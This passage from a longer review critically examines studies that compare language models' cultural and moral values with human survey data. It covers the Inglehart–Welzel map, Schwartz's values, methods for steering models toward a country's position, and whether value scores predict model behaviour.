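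Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that handle a language better also represent its speakers' opinions better. They prompted the models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese without naming a country, since few users tell a chatbot their nationality. Among Google's Gemma models, better language ability went with better representation in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, the relationship was clearly positive only in English, and it was negative in Dutch. The published version adds a third family, OLMo, with inconsistent results.

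The highest correlations between models and publics were around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. All six Gemma and OpenAI models leaned toward American opinion in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Better command of a language therefore doesn't reliably make a model's answers closer to those of its speakers.

Noise probably explains part of the gap between 0.4 and the figures for countries. The models' profiles changed more between repetitions than human profiles did when Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the survey data. A model's consistency also predicted its alignment better than its language ability did. If a model's profile correlates at 0.4 with itself on repetition, and the human profile at 0.75, even a model with exactly the right underlying opinions would typically score √(0.4 × 0.75), or about 0.55.

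A rank correlation also does not measure the level of support. If 20, 40 and 60 percent of a public favour three proposals, and 50, 70 and 90 percent of a model's imagined respondents do, the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet the model has turned one minority position into an even split and another into a majority. The method is best suited to showing which issues a model treats as more popular than others.

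### Country and social group in Europe

Most of these studies compare models with whole countries, so they can't show which people within a country a model is close to. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, researchers at Ghent University compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the 2023–2024 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, each received 47 questions on topics including trust, climate, gay rights and Schwartz's values.

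The researchers asked every question 20 times and kept each model's most common answer. They then scored each pair of one person and one model on each question as

1 − (difference between the answers) / (number of response options),

and averaged the scores. The models averaged between 0.58 and 0.75. These figures look higher than they should, because two people at opposite ends of a five-point scale would still score 0.2.

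The formula also favours cautious models, because an answer of 3 on a five-point scale scores at least 0.6 against any person's answer. The two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the two the researchers singled out for tending to choose the midpoint. The researchers' extra checks suggest that this tendency doesn't explain the main differences between groups of people, but it makes the ranking of models hard to trust.

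Taken together, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.090 between the two. No single social characteristic showed a gap that large. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, people who felt financially comfortable scored 0.039 higher than those in the most difficulty, and women scored 0.010 higher than men. People with more education also tended to be closer to the models.

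Country alone explained 7 percent of the variance in people's scores for Mistral Large, 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22 percent for the other models. Fifteen social characteristics together, such as income, religion and education, explained no more than country did. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 percent, which means that much of the variance each explains is not explained by the other. Giving every country the same mix of social groups hardly changed the gaps between countries. An evaluator would have to report scores by both country and social group to show the consistent advantage for richer and better-educated people and the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, most of which social characteristics don't explain.

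Country explained much less of the variance for most models when the researchers used only Schwartz's 21 value questions. Even with all the questions, more than half of the variance remained unexplained, although some of that is noise in people's answers.

These percentages measure how far people's answers are from a model's, not how much people differ from each other. If a model answers 5, people who answer 3 and 7 get the same score. A country whose people are split on either side of the model could therefore look uniform in this analysis.

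### Distances between countries inside models

Researchers can also examine how a model represents countries internally, rather than looking at its answers. In October 2026, *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues) did this with three open-weight models. The researchers wrote prompts that named a country and described an everyday situation, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. For each country, they averaged the model's internal states just before it began to answer, then measured how far apart the countries' averages were.

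They compared these distances with those from the World Values Survey for 43 countries (903 pairs). Countries with similar survey answers also tended to be close together inside the models, with correlations of 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Neighbouring countries often have similar values, so Arif and colleagues also removed the effect of geography, which lowered the correlations to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44. The models therefore seem to represent some cultural similarity that geography doesn't explain.

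The correlation of 0.28 is modest, though, since it means that the two rankings of distances share only 8 percent of their variance. The result also depends on which layer is measured. Gemma reached 0.53 at a later layer and Llama reached 0.51 at an earlier one, but Arif and colleagues rightly reported the layers they had fixed in advance. The situations also differed between countries, so two countries may be close partly because their prompts described similar situations.

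This comparison still relied partly on the value map, because its survey profiles combined 33 questions with the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. Including the axes gives extra weight to the subjects they cover.

Internal distances are also a poor guide to what a model will answer. When Arif and colleagues added a false statement about a country's customs to the prompt, the share of Llama's advice that matched the real customs fell from 58 to 18 percent. The distances between countries inside Llama barely changed (their correlation with the original distances was 0.96), so a developer who monitored only those distances would have missed the failure.

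### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies reports both map distance and answer-level distance for the same models and countries. Tao and colleagues, Nguyen and Ahmad, and Eren and colleagues measure distance on the map. Libovický and the Ghent researchers compare answers without placing their models on the map. Daryani and colleagues come closest to reporting both, but they give the components of each axis only as averages over countries and models. It is therefore unclear how often the model closest to a country on the map would no longer be closest if an evaluator compared the answers. Anyone who has placed a model on the map already has its ten answers, so filling this gap would take little extra work.

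Answer-level scores require more repetition because single answers are noisier than averages of several items. Libovický found that the mean squared difference needed about 100 runs to stabilize and that Kullback–Leibler divergence needed several hundred, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

Comparing answers on many questions also creates many chances to find a difference by accident. Comparing one model with six countries on 143 questions requires 858 tests. Even if the model matched every country perfectly, about 43 of those tests would show a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold.

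Weighting is harder to fix because more data doesn't help. If every question counts equally, a model is penalized as much for misjudging whether work should come before spare time as for an equally large error about abortion. Topics with more questions also count for more, as they do on Daryani and colleagues' axes. Schwartz's portraits supply 21 of the 47 questions in the Ghent study, but nobody chose that share on the grounds that those questions matter most to users.

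The choice of questions also matters. The Ghent researchers removed eight that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Any total score involves choosing which questions to count, and a single average compresses the answers even further than a two-axis map does.

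## Experiments that move models toward a target position

Some researchers compare a model with a public and then adjust the model until the two match. If the target is a point on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a perfect match fixes two weighted sums of ten answers. The answers can still vary in eight independent ways that the target doesn't constrain. How they change in those ways depends on the model's existing tendencies and on how the developer adjusts it.

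### Two ways to reach the same target

Suppose an axis adds two standardised answers, one on the importance of God (with secular answers counting as positive) and one on the acceptance of abortion. The target public is more religious and more accepting of abortion than the world average. The model starts too secular, and a developer adjusts it until its sum matches the public's.

| | God | Abortion | Sum | Total squared error |
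|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target public | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Model before | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Model after the smallest possible change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model after a change to abortion only | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 2.88 |

The smallest change lowers the model's answers about God and abortion equally. The abortion answer gets slightly worse, but the total error falls by two-thirds. If the answer about God does not change, the abortion answer has to change more, and the total error nearly doubles. In both cases, the model matches the target perfectly on this axis.

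On a map with perpendicular axes of length one, the smallest change that reaches the target leaves the residual unchanged, so the squared answer-level distance falls by the squared map distance. Optimising map distance therefore doesn't have to make a model's answers worse overall, even if it makes some of them worse.

Real methods rarely make the smallest change. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, alters numbers that the model uses for all its answers, so correcting one answer can change others. A prompt that names a country can shift every answer the model associates with that country. If the model has learned how values go together in Jordan, moving it toward Jordan's point on the map may also correct answers that the target doesn't control. But if its associations are wrong, those answers may get worse.

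### Naming a country

The first large test on the map used only prompts. Tao and colleagues told each of their five GPT models that it was an average person born and living in a particular country, and repeated this for every country on their map. GPT-4o's average distance from the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and for Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Naming the country reduced the distance for 71 to 81 percent of countries, depending on the model.

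For other countries, the prompt moved GPT-4o farther from the target. Its distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. Part of this pattern follows from where each country started. GPT-4o's default position was already so close to Finland's that naming Finland could bring it at most 0.20 closer. If a prompted model typically lands about 1.57 from its target, wherever that is, prompting will tend to increase the distance for countries that started closer than that and reduce it for the rest. Taiwan doesn't fit this explanation, because its distance was already well above 1.57 and still rose.

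The Finnish result is more informative about individual answers than the Jordanian one. The prompt must have moved GPT-4o's point by at least 2.23 units when the point should hardly have moved, so some of the ten answers must have become clearly wrong for Finland. The distance of 0.36 from Jordan doesn't show whether the model gave nearly the right answers or overstated both how religious Jordanians are and how readily they accept abortion, since these two errors cancel on the traditional/secular axis.

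Evidence from separate questions suggests that naming a country leaves many of a model's tendencies in place. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in eleven languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Naming the country improved the match with its people's answers more than using its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

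Neither method removed the models' systematic bias toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. This supports the idea that a model's default behaviour determines whatever the prompt doesn't specify, although the study's prompts named a country and did not optimise a map position. The study found that existing errors persisted, not that prompts created new ones.

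### Searching for a better prompt

Eren and colleagues used map distance as an explicit objective. Their program tries instructions for playing a citizen of a given country and keeps the one with the smallest average distance across a set of training countries. They compared two search methods, COPRO and MIPROv2. COPRO repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps the best version, while MIPROv2 searches more widely and can add worked examples. A second language model, either small or large, proposes the candidate instructions.

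They applied this to five open-weight models. The table shows average map distances. The main comparison is the hand-written prompt "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name.

| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | MIPROv2, large proposer | Range of the other three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 | 1.02–1.50 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 1.16–1.30 |
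| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 | 2.18–2.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 1.70–1.84 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.77–2.02 |

Eren and colleagues write that the search beat the hand-written prompt in most settings, but their figures show this in only 8 of the 20 combinations of model, search method and proposer. With the best search method and proposer, the optimised prompt beat the hand-written one for four of the five models, and for Llama 4 it cut the distance by more than half. For Llama 3.3, the hand-written prompt beat every optimised prompt.

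To measure these distances, Eren and colleagues divided the countries into five groups, searched for an instruction on four of them, tested it on the fifth, and rotated the groups. This guards against an instruction that suits only the countries used in the search. But the test still uses the same ten questions and two coordinates as the search.

Using one instruction for all countries limits how far the search can exploit errors that cancel. A prompt that produces offsetting errors for Jordan probably won't do so for Brazil and Japan. But errors that cancel in every country would still go unnoticed, for instance if a prompt made every simulated public somewhat too religious and somewhat too accepting of abortion.

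Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues both judge success by map distance alone, so neither study shows whether prompting damaged answers outside the target. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance does not guarantee culturally appropriate behaviour in conversation, document analysis or decision support, and recommend testing such tasks.

### Ten value scores as the target

A target with more axes controls more disagreements, if the scores measure what their names suggest. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented a framework that converts answers to 242 World Values Survey questions into scores for Schwartz's ten basic values. They used it to compare 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents and to steer two small models toward chosen scores.

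The survey wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues used five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to match its questions to those values. Each model listed the values involved in a question, and a majority vote determined the final match. A respondent's score for a value is the unweighted average of their answers to its questions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A question matched to several values counts equally toward each.

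An example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. For a question about how important friends are in life, all five models chose stimulation and conformity. The example doesn't mention benevolence, though the paper defines that value as concern for the welfare of people close to oneself. Stimulation and conformity lie on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle, so valuing friends highly moves a person toward both excitement and restraint. The researchers treat unanimity as high confidence, but the five models learned from much of the same text and could easily share a mistake. The human answers would be a more independent test, because questions that reflect the same value should correlate across respondents.

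The resulting human scores also look odd. Power is the second-highest value for the average respondent, behind universalism, but Fischer and Schwartz had found that values related to autonomy, competence and close ties ranked high almost everywhere. The difference may come from using a plain average, which gives a value a high score if its questions are easy to agree with.

Ten scores computed from 242 answers leave at least 232 independent directions in which the answers can change without affecting any score. Some scores may also depend on very few questions. The reported shifts in the power score are all close to multiples of one-sixth, as they would be if that score averaged two four-point questions. In that case, a developer could raise a model's power score substantially by changing its answers to those two questions.

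The framework steers a model with the least intensive method that moves a given value about as far as national populations typically differ from one another. It starts with prompts, then moves to step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning, and recommends further pre-training if none of these works. In one test, a prompt raised a Qwen model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, but none of the methods tested moved the same model's tradition score far enough. This makes the second outcome in the example about God and abortion plausible, because if a target combines answers that are hard to change with answers that are easy to change, the whole shift may come from the easy ones.

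Zhang, Chen and colleagues set targets for power, tradition, stimulation and universalism in turn, and report that the other nine scores changed little. This is a better check than map distance, but it still covers only scores, not individual answers. Suppose a prompt lowers stimulation partly by making friends less important. Conformity should fall too, because both scores use the question about friends. If it doesn't, another answer that counts toward conformity may have risen to compensate, leaving the score stable even though two answers changed.

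They also tested whether their recommendations held up on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training. For each of the ten values in both models, they compared the recommended method with the least resource-intensive one that worked on the new data. They report that the two matched in 14 of 20 cases, or 70 percent. But prompts alone were enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so a developer who always recommended prompts would have been right 85 percent of the time. The test also measures only the size of a shift, not its direction, so it doesn't show that the model's answers moved closer to anyone's values.

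### Training on the survey answers themselves

Another approach skips the scores and trains a model directly on a country's survey answers. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, did this for ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish and Arabic (represented by Iraq and Jordan). For each culture, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. They then tested the adapters on tasks outside the survey, mainly judging whether 68,607 texts in various languages were offensive.

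The training raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) of the base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to follow instructions, from 23.8 to 27.2. It lowered the instruction-tuned version's score from 30.0 to 28.0, with the largest loss on Spanish texts, from 39.1 to 25.9. Both versions gave fewer invalid responses after training, so Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute the gains to better instruction-following rather than a better grasp of cultural values.

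C-DIST also measures whether the adapters kept the cultures distinct. For each culture, it divides the score of that culture's adapter on the culture's texts by the highest score any adapter got on them, then averages the ratios. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, the Korean ratio is 0.75. The instruction-tuned Llama averaged 0.76 after training on survey answers, so an adapter for another culture often did better than the culture's own.

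Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey training tends to make cultures more alike. C-DIST can't establish this, because ten identical adapters would get the same score on any given set of texts, and C-DIST would be a perfect 1. A score of 0.76 shows that the adapters differed in ways that didn't suit their cultures. The survey data used for training is stronger evidence of similarity, because many groups overlapped when the researchers plotted it, although the Arabic and Chinese groups stood apart. The survey may therefore provide too little information to teach a model the differences that matter for judging offensive language.

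Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms, to the survey answers raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 for Google's Gemma, and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen. Adding Wikipedia articles instead helped only Llama, and using all three sources left Llama's score unchanged and lowered the other two. Descriptions of how people behave seem to add something that survey answers lack, but adding more cultural text doesn't always improve the score.

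Survey training lowered average scores on MMLU, a test of subjects such as mathematics and biology, but the drop may not reflect a loss of factual knowledge. The average fell from 35.1 to 33.6 for the base Llama and from 45.4 to 42.8 for the instruction-tuned one. (The paper's text describes the second change as an improvement, but its table shows a fall.) The base model's results ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish adapter to 48.7 with the Bengali one. Answers about family and religion in Bangladesh are unlikely to have taught the model biology, so much of this variation probably comes from how well each adapter follows the test's format. Training on survey answers and NormAd together raised the instruction-tuned model's score to 50.4, above its original 45.4, which also suggests that survey training had not erased its knowledge.

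These tests provide evidence that training a model toward survey answers can make it worse at something else. They don't isolate the effect of reducing answers to a few axes, because the training used the answers themselves.

### What the training examples leave out

Developers often fine-tune models on preference data, in which people choose the best of several responses to the same request. The model can learn only from differences between those responses. If none of them is religious, people who would prefer a religious response can't express that preference.

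Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and built a large preference dataset called Community Alignment. They began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel advice, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the responses, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was Llama's default answer.

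Zhang, Milli and colleagues chose four dimensions in advance: the two Inglehart–Welzel axes, Hofstede's contrast between individualism and collectivism, and traditional versus progressive gender roles. The two Inglehart–Welzel axes accounted for 70 percent of the requests, and the main results concern only these. The researchers acknowledge that the axes don't cover all human values. They argue that preference data should at least let a model learn differences this broad, so failure on these axes would be serious. This is a sound use of a value map because the argument doesn't require the map to be complete.

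People's choices averaged near the balanced response in every country, but many fell in each quarter of the map. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their responses were on the secular and self-expression side. The researchers calculate that the models covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. They counted a person as covered if, on each axis, the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model.

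Chance explains part of the difference in spread between people and models. If the requests were split evenly between the two axes, each person's score on an axis is based on about seven choices, and each model's on about 21. If the traditional, balanced and secular responses are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the scores of people who chose among them at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Averaging also makes people who alternate between the extremes look balanced. But neither effect explains why the models all ended up on the same side, which is the more important finding for training.

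Asking a model for several responses separately did little to widen the range of values expressed. A set of four contained at least one traditional response only 15 percent of the time, and at least one survival-oriented response 30 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for four responses at once and told the model to represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. Models fine-tuned on the ordinary sets beat the originals at expressing a chosen value only about as often as chance would predict, while models fine-tuned on the more varied sets did so roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time.

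In those training experiments, GPT-4o chose the preferred responses to match one end of an Inglehart–Welzel axis, and it also scored the results. The experiments show that a model can learn to move along an axis, but not what happens to its other values. The published dataset is broader because it contains 233,319 comparisons that people made for their own reasons, which they explained in 44 percent of cases. A developer can train on these choices without first reducing them to axes, although the available responses still limit what people can express.

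### Checks outside the target

The most direct safeguard is to leave some questions out of the objective and check whether the answers to them also improve. The choice of questions matters. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) tests models fine-tuned to represent world regions on ten World Values Survey questions, a selection modelled on the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) uses 44 separate questions about social values, norms and stereotypes, and asks them of models playing 1,000 people from each of five countries, with demographic details taken from real respondents. Using more questions makes a few errors harder to miss, as long as the evaluator reports the result for each question or measures the error on each before averaging.

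Matching the whole distribution of answers is another safeguard, since it can reveal a model that gets a public's average right but not its disagreements. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a version of Wasserstein distance that sums two parts, the squared distance between the average scores and a term for differences in spread and correlation. The first part made up about 92 percent of the squared gap between models and people. The second still matters, because 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national population. But they compare distributions of the ten value scores, so the measure can't detect differences lost in converting answers to 242 questions into those scores. Libovický recommends using several measures together, including one for how answers to different questions correlate.

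Eren and colleagues could test untargeted answers with a small change to their method. They could leave the abortion item out when calculating map distance, search for a prompt using the other nine items, and then compare the model's answer on abortion with each country's. Repeating this for all ten items would show which answers tend to improve along with the rest of the axis and which need separate targets.

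Questions that were not used to build the map would be a harder test. Inglehart and Welzel expected South Africans and Filipinos to differ widely on whether men have more right to scarce jobs, even though their countries were at nearly the same point on the map. A model prompted into the correct position for each country would have to use its own knowledge to reproduce that difference.

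## Whether value scores predict what a model does

A model that gave the right answer to every survey question might still not act on those answers. The differences a value map discards matter to users if they change what a model does, so researchers have begun to compare models' value scores with their choices, ratings and written advice.

### What national scores predict

The best evidence that compact value scores are predictive comes from comparing countries. National self-expression scores are stable between survey waves. Inglehart and Welzel found that they correlate at 0.85 with an index of effective democracy across 90 societies, and at an average of 0.79 with ten measures of political and social conditions. Among countries that had been equally democratic in the mid-1980s, those with higher self-expression scores in 1990 went on to become more democratic, and the scores accounted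 for just over half of the variation in that change. A single number that predicts this much is clearly useful, although researchers dispute whether such links prove that the scores mean the same thing everywhere.

A value score that predicts differences between countries may not predict one model's choices, because averaging over a population can turn a weak correlation into a strong one. Suppose a value correlates at only 0.2 with how individuals act, so it explains 4 percent of the variance in their conduct, and differences between countries account for 20 percent of the variance in the value. If the other influences on conduct are unrelated to country, they mostly cancel out in national samples of 1,000 people. The correlation between the national averages for the value and for conduct is then about 0.95.

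Averaging a model's behaviour over thousands of requests cancels out only the influences that differ from one request to the next, and leaves any that are specific to the model.

Models also differ less from one another than countries do. In Inglehart and Welzel's data, the average correlation of 0.79 falls to 0.66 among high-income societies, which resemble each other more. Nearly all the models that researchers have placed on the map fall on the self-expression side, so their scores offer less variation to predict from.

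### One model, several ways of asking

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model expresses the same values however researchers question it. The study used 35 versions of small and medium-sized open-weight models, from families such as Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Most of the 15 base versions failed to answer in the required format.

The models received Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire and 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over the use of AI. They responded to the situations in three formats:

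- **Rating:** the model sees one suggested response and says how much it resembles its own thoughts.
- **Choice:** the model picks one of two suggested responses, which it sees in both orders.
- **Free text:** the model writes its own short answer without seeing any suggestions.

Another language model scored each suggested or written response on how far it supported each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers used these scores to rank the values for each format, then compared the rankings across formats within each model.

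| Rankings compared | Models with usable data | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 23 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | 0.44 |
| Questionnaire and free text | 14 | 0.04 |

The correlation of 0.04 suggests that a model's questionnaire scores barely predict the values in its written answers. The correlation for any one model is imprecise, since two random rankings of ten values often correlate at 0.3 or −0.3 by chance, and the correlations for the fourteen models ranged from −0.18 to 0.46. The questionnaire also differs from the free-text task in format and subject, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference matters.

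Some of the mismatch comes from how often a value is relevant. Universalism ranked second on the questionnaire but ninth in free text. The scoring model detected it in only 4.5 percent of the written answers, though almost all of those supported it. But ranking each value by its support in only the answers where it was detected raises the correlation between the average questionnaire and free-text profiles only from 0.15 to 0.26. This comparison uses the published averages, which cover slightly different sets of models.

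The scoring model was also unreliable. It found no values in 47 percent of the written answers. When compared with three people's labels for 200 answers, it scored 0.59 at detecting whether a value was present, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Poor scoring weakens every correlation with free text, yet the correlations for ratings and choices still reached 0.44 and 0.50. However, those two comparisons used the same situations and the same scoring model on both sides, so shared errors could have raised the correlations.

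Some of the results don't depend on value scores. Among the ten models that met all the study's requirements, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers later offered models their own written answers alongside the suggested ones, every model with enough usable data usually preferred its own, though the reason may have been style rather than values. Models' concrete responses therefore seem more consistent than their value scores.

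But even when a model rates concrete responses, its ratings can differ from what it chooses or writes. In a situation involving a divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and finding support. When it had to choose between responses, it consistently picked a different one, and in its own written answer it recommended seeing a lawyer and making a plan.

Didenko and colleagues cite the correlation of 0.04 as a reason to use a single format in their own benchmark. This avoids mixing incompatible scores, but it leaves open whether scores from that format predict what a model does outside it. *STONIC* also tested no proprietary models, and each model answered each prompt only once.

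### Donations and hypothetical actions

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, compared questionnaire scores with decisions about money. They told 21 models, all now outdated, to play 60 of J. R. R. Tolkien's characters. In each role, after a short conversation on an unrelated topic, the model answered Schwartz's questionnaire and decided how many of ten coins to give to various beggars. In the steadier models, characters with higher scores for benevolence and universalism gave more, and those with higher scores for power and achievement gave less. Schwartz's theory would predict this, but the correlations were weak, below 0.3 even for benevolence in Mixtral, one of the steadiest models.

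A new topic of conversation changed how the characters ranked on both value scores and donations. For Mixtral, the characters' value scores after one conversation correlated at only 0.43 with their scores after another, and their donations at only 0.31. If these changes were random, even a perfect link between values and donations would produce a correlation of only about √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. A correlation just under 0.3 would then be most of that maximum.

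The donation task compares characters with one another, so it mainly tests whether a model can play generous and selfish people consistently. It doesn't show whether the model's default values predict its behavior. Mixtral ranked its values much more steadily without a role to play, with a correlation of 0.84 across topics, while the correlation for one version of Llama 2 was only 0.17.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with their ratings of related actions. For each question, GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday situations, each with two actions that reflect opposite answers. In one situation, for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in. The main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility.

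A model that puts more weight on one answer should give the matching action a higher rating. The correlation between weight and rating was usually 0.1 to 0.3. It reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models, while some smaller models showed no significant correlation or a negative one.

Shen and colleagues did not combine the answers into axes, so projection can't explain these weak correlations. The situations might explain some of the weakness, because a person who cares deeply about family could well think that assisted living is best for the parents. GPT-4 checked whether each action fitted its value, but without ratings from people it is hard to know how strong the correlation should be. A rating of an action is also only an opinion about it.

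### Realistic items and open answers

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses people's answers to determine which items measure a value. The researchers collected 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice column or a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five responses to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts. The raters also completed Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. A response is used to measure a value only if its similarity ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' scores for that value.

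This is better than asking annotators which value a text seems to express. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two older datasets in this way, only 5 percent of the items from one and 10 percent from the other matched their original labels.

Some of the new matches are probably due to chance too. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4 percent of the time. Han and colleagues found 549 matches when comparing 520 responses with ten values, but about 220 would be expected even if no response reflected any value. Averaging over many responses reduces the effect of these chance matches.

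The selection also excludes responses that people disagree about for reasons none of Schwartz's ten values captures, however much the disagreement matters to users. A link found in people also may not hold in models. When Chetvergov and colleagues used these 104 situations, models' ratings predicted their choices about 62 percent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 percent for the other three sets.

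*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) changed the answer format instead. It gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and told them to answer as a middle-aged man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The models either chose from fixed options, in normal or reverse order, or responded to a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable." Those responding to a statement were told either to take a clear stance or to comment freely, and GPT-4o converted the comments to the survey's scales.

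Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a country's survey answers better when they can respond freely. The average gain is modest. For Germany and the United States, with prompts in English, agreement averaged 64 out of 100 with fixed options, 63 in reverse order, 65 with a clear stance and 70 with free comment. (The Bangladeshi results are doubtful, because for all five models three of the four published scores in Bengali repeat the English scores, shifted by one column.)

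Individual models changed much more. Llama 3.3's agreement with the United States rose from 47 with fixed options to 76 with free comment, while GPT-4o's agreement with Germany fell from 75 to 68. The format can therefore change which model looks better aligned. But a free comment on abortion is still an answer to a survey question, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when a user needs help with a decision.

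### Predicting safety scores

Compact scores did best in a test by Ye, Xie and colleagues (*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, 2024). They measured the values of 17 models, most of them since replaced, and trained a linear classifier to predict the models' relative safety from a weighted sum of the value scores. The classifier was 57 percent accurate with scores from questionnaires, not much better than chance, and 86 percent accurate with scores from the models' free responses. Hofstede's dimensions predicted safety better than Schwartz's ten values did. Long-term orientation was associated with safer models and masculinity with less safe ones.

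The 86 percent figure therefore shows that a few numbers can summarise a model's behaviour well enough to predict similar behaviour. But the free responses answered prompts from the same safety project that supplied the benchmark. A model that refuses to help with a crime is directly showing that it is safe in that respect, and a value score computed from the refusal will reflect this. The 57 percent figure is more relevant to value maps, because they rely on survey questions.

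Both figures are uncertain. Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 30 random divisions of the same 17 models, and the accuracies had standard deviations of 14 points for free responses and 26 for questionnaires. They also reported only the best-performing set of values for each method. The free-response scores came from ValueLlama, a scoring model that later agreed poorly with human labels in *STONIC*. However, the *STONIC* test covered only whether a value was present, a slightly different task from the one ValueLlama was trained for.

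### Why prediction is weak

Value scores might fail to predict a model's behaviour for several reasons. The axes may discard the questionnaire answers that matter for behaviour, the questionnaire may not measure anything that guides the model, or the model's values may vary too much with the situation for any fixed score to predict what it does. Adding axes would help only with the first problem, and better questions would help only if the model has stable values to measure.

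An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by recording the behaviour of many models in two separate sets of situations. The evaluator would then predict behaviour in one set from behaviour in the other, from the individual survey answers, and from the axis scores. The correlations in the table are invented to show what we would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Prediction from other behaviour | Prediction from separate answers | Prediction from axis scores |
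|---|---|---|---|
| The axes discard what matters | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The questionnaire doesn't measure the model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The model's values vary with the situation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The evaluator would have to test each prediction on models not used to fit it, because a prediction based on ten separate answers can fit noise more easily than one based on two axis scores.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the axes aren't the only cause of poor prediction, because separate answers predicted poorly too. *STONIC* suggests that the questionnaire contributes, since ratings and choices in concrete situations agreed with free text much better than the questionnaire did. In its free-text results, security was the leading value in conflicts over AI and conformity was the leading value in everyday dilemmas, although this difference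 may only reflect which values the situations raised. Kovač and colleagues' characters varied even when only the topic of an earlier conversation changed, but Didenko and colleagues found that models' rankings stay partly the same when the role and theme change.

Looking inside a model may help to separate the explanations. *BACH-V* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. A probe for one value responded more strongly to text about that value than to text about others, whether the text discussed the value in general, described an event or explained a decision. Models therefore seem to connect abstract values with concrete cases. But a probe can detect that a text concerns tradition without showing whether the model favours tradition. A more informative experiment would strengthen the internal signal for a value and check whether the model's survey answers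 and advice both change. If only the survey answers changed, the questionnaire would be a poor guide to the advice.

None of these studies predicts the same behaviour from both axis scores and the separate answers behind them, so the effect of compression on prediction remains unmeasured. Either could predict better. Averaged answers predicted Americans' presidential votes better than separate answers did, probably in part because a vote reflects general leanings. A request for help with a divorce is much more specific, and a model's view of divorce may well predict its response better than a score that combines divorce with other subjects.
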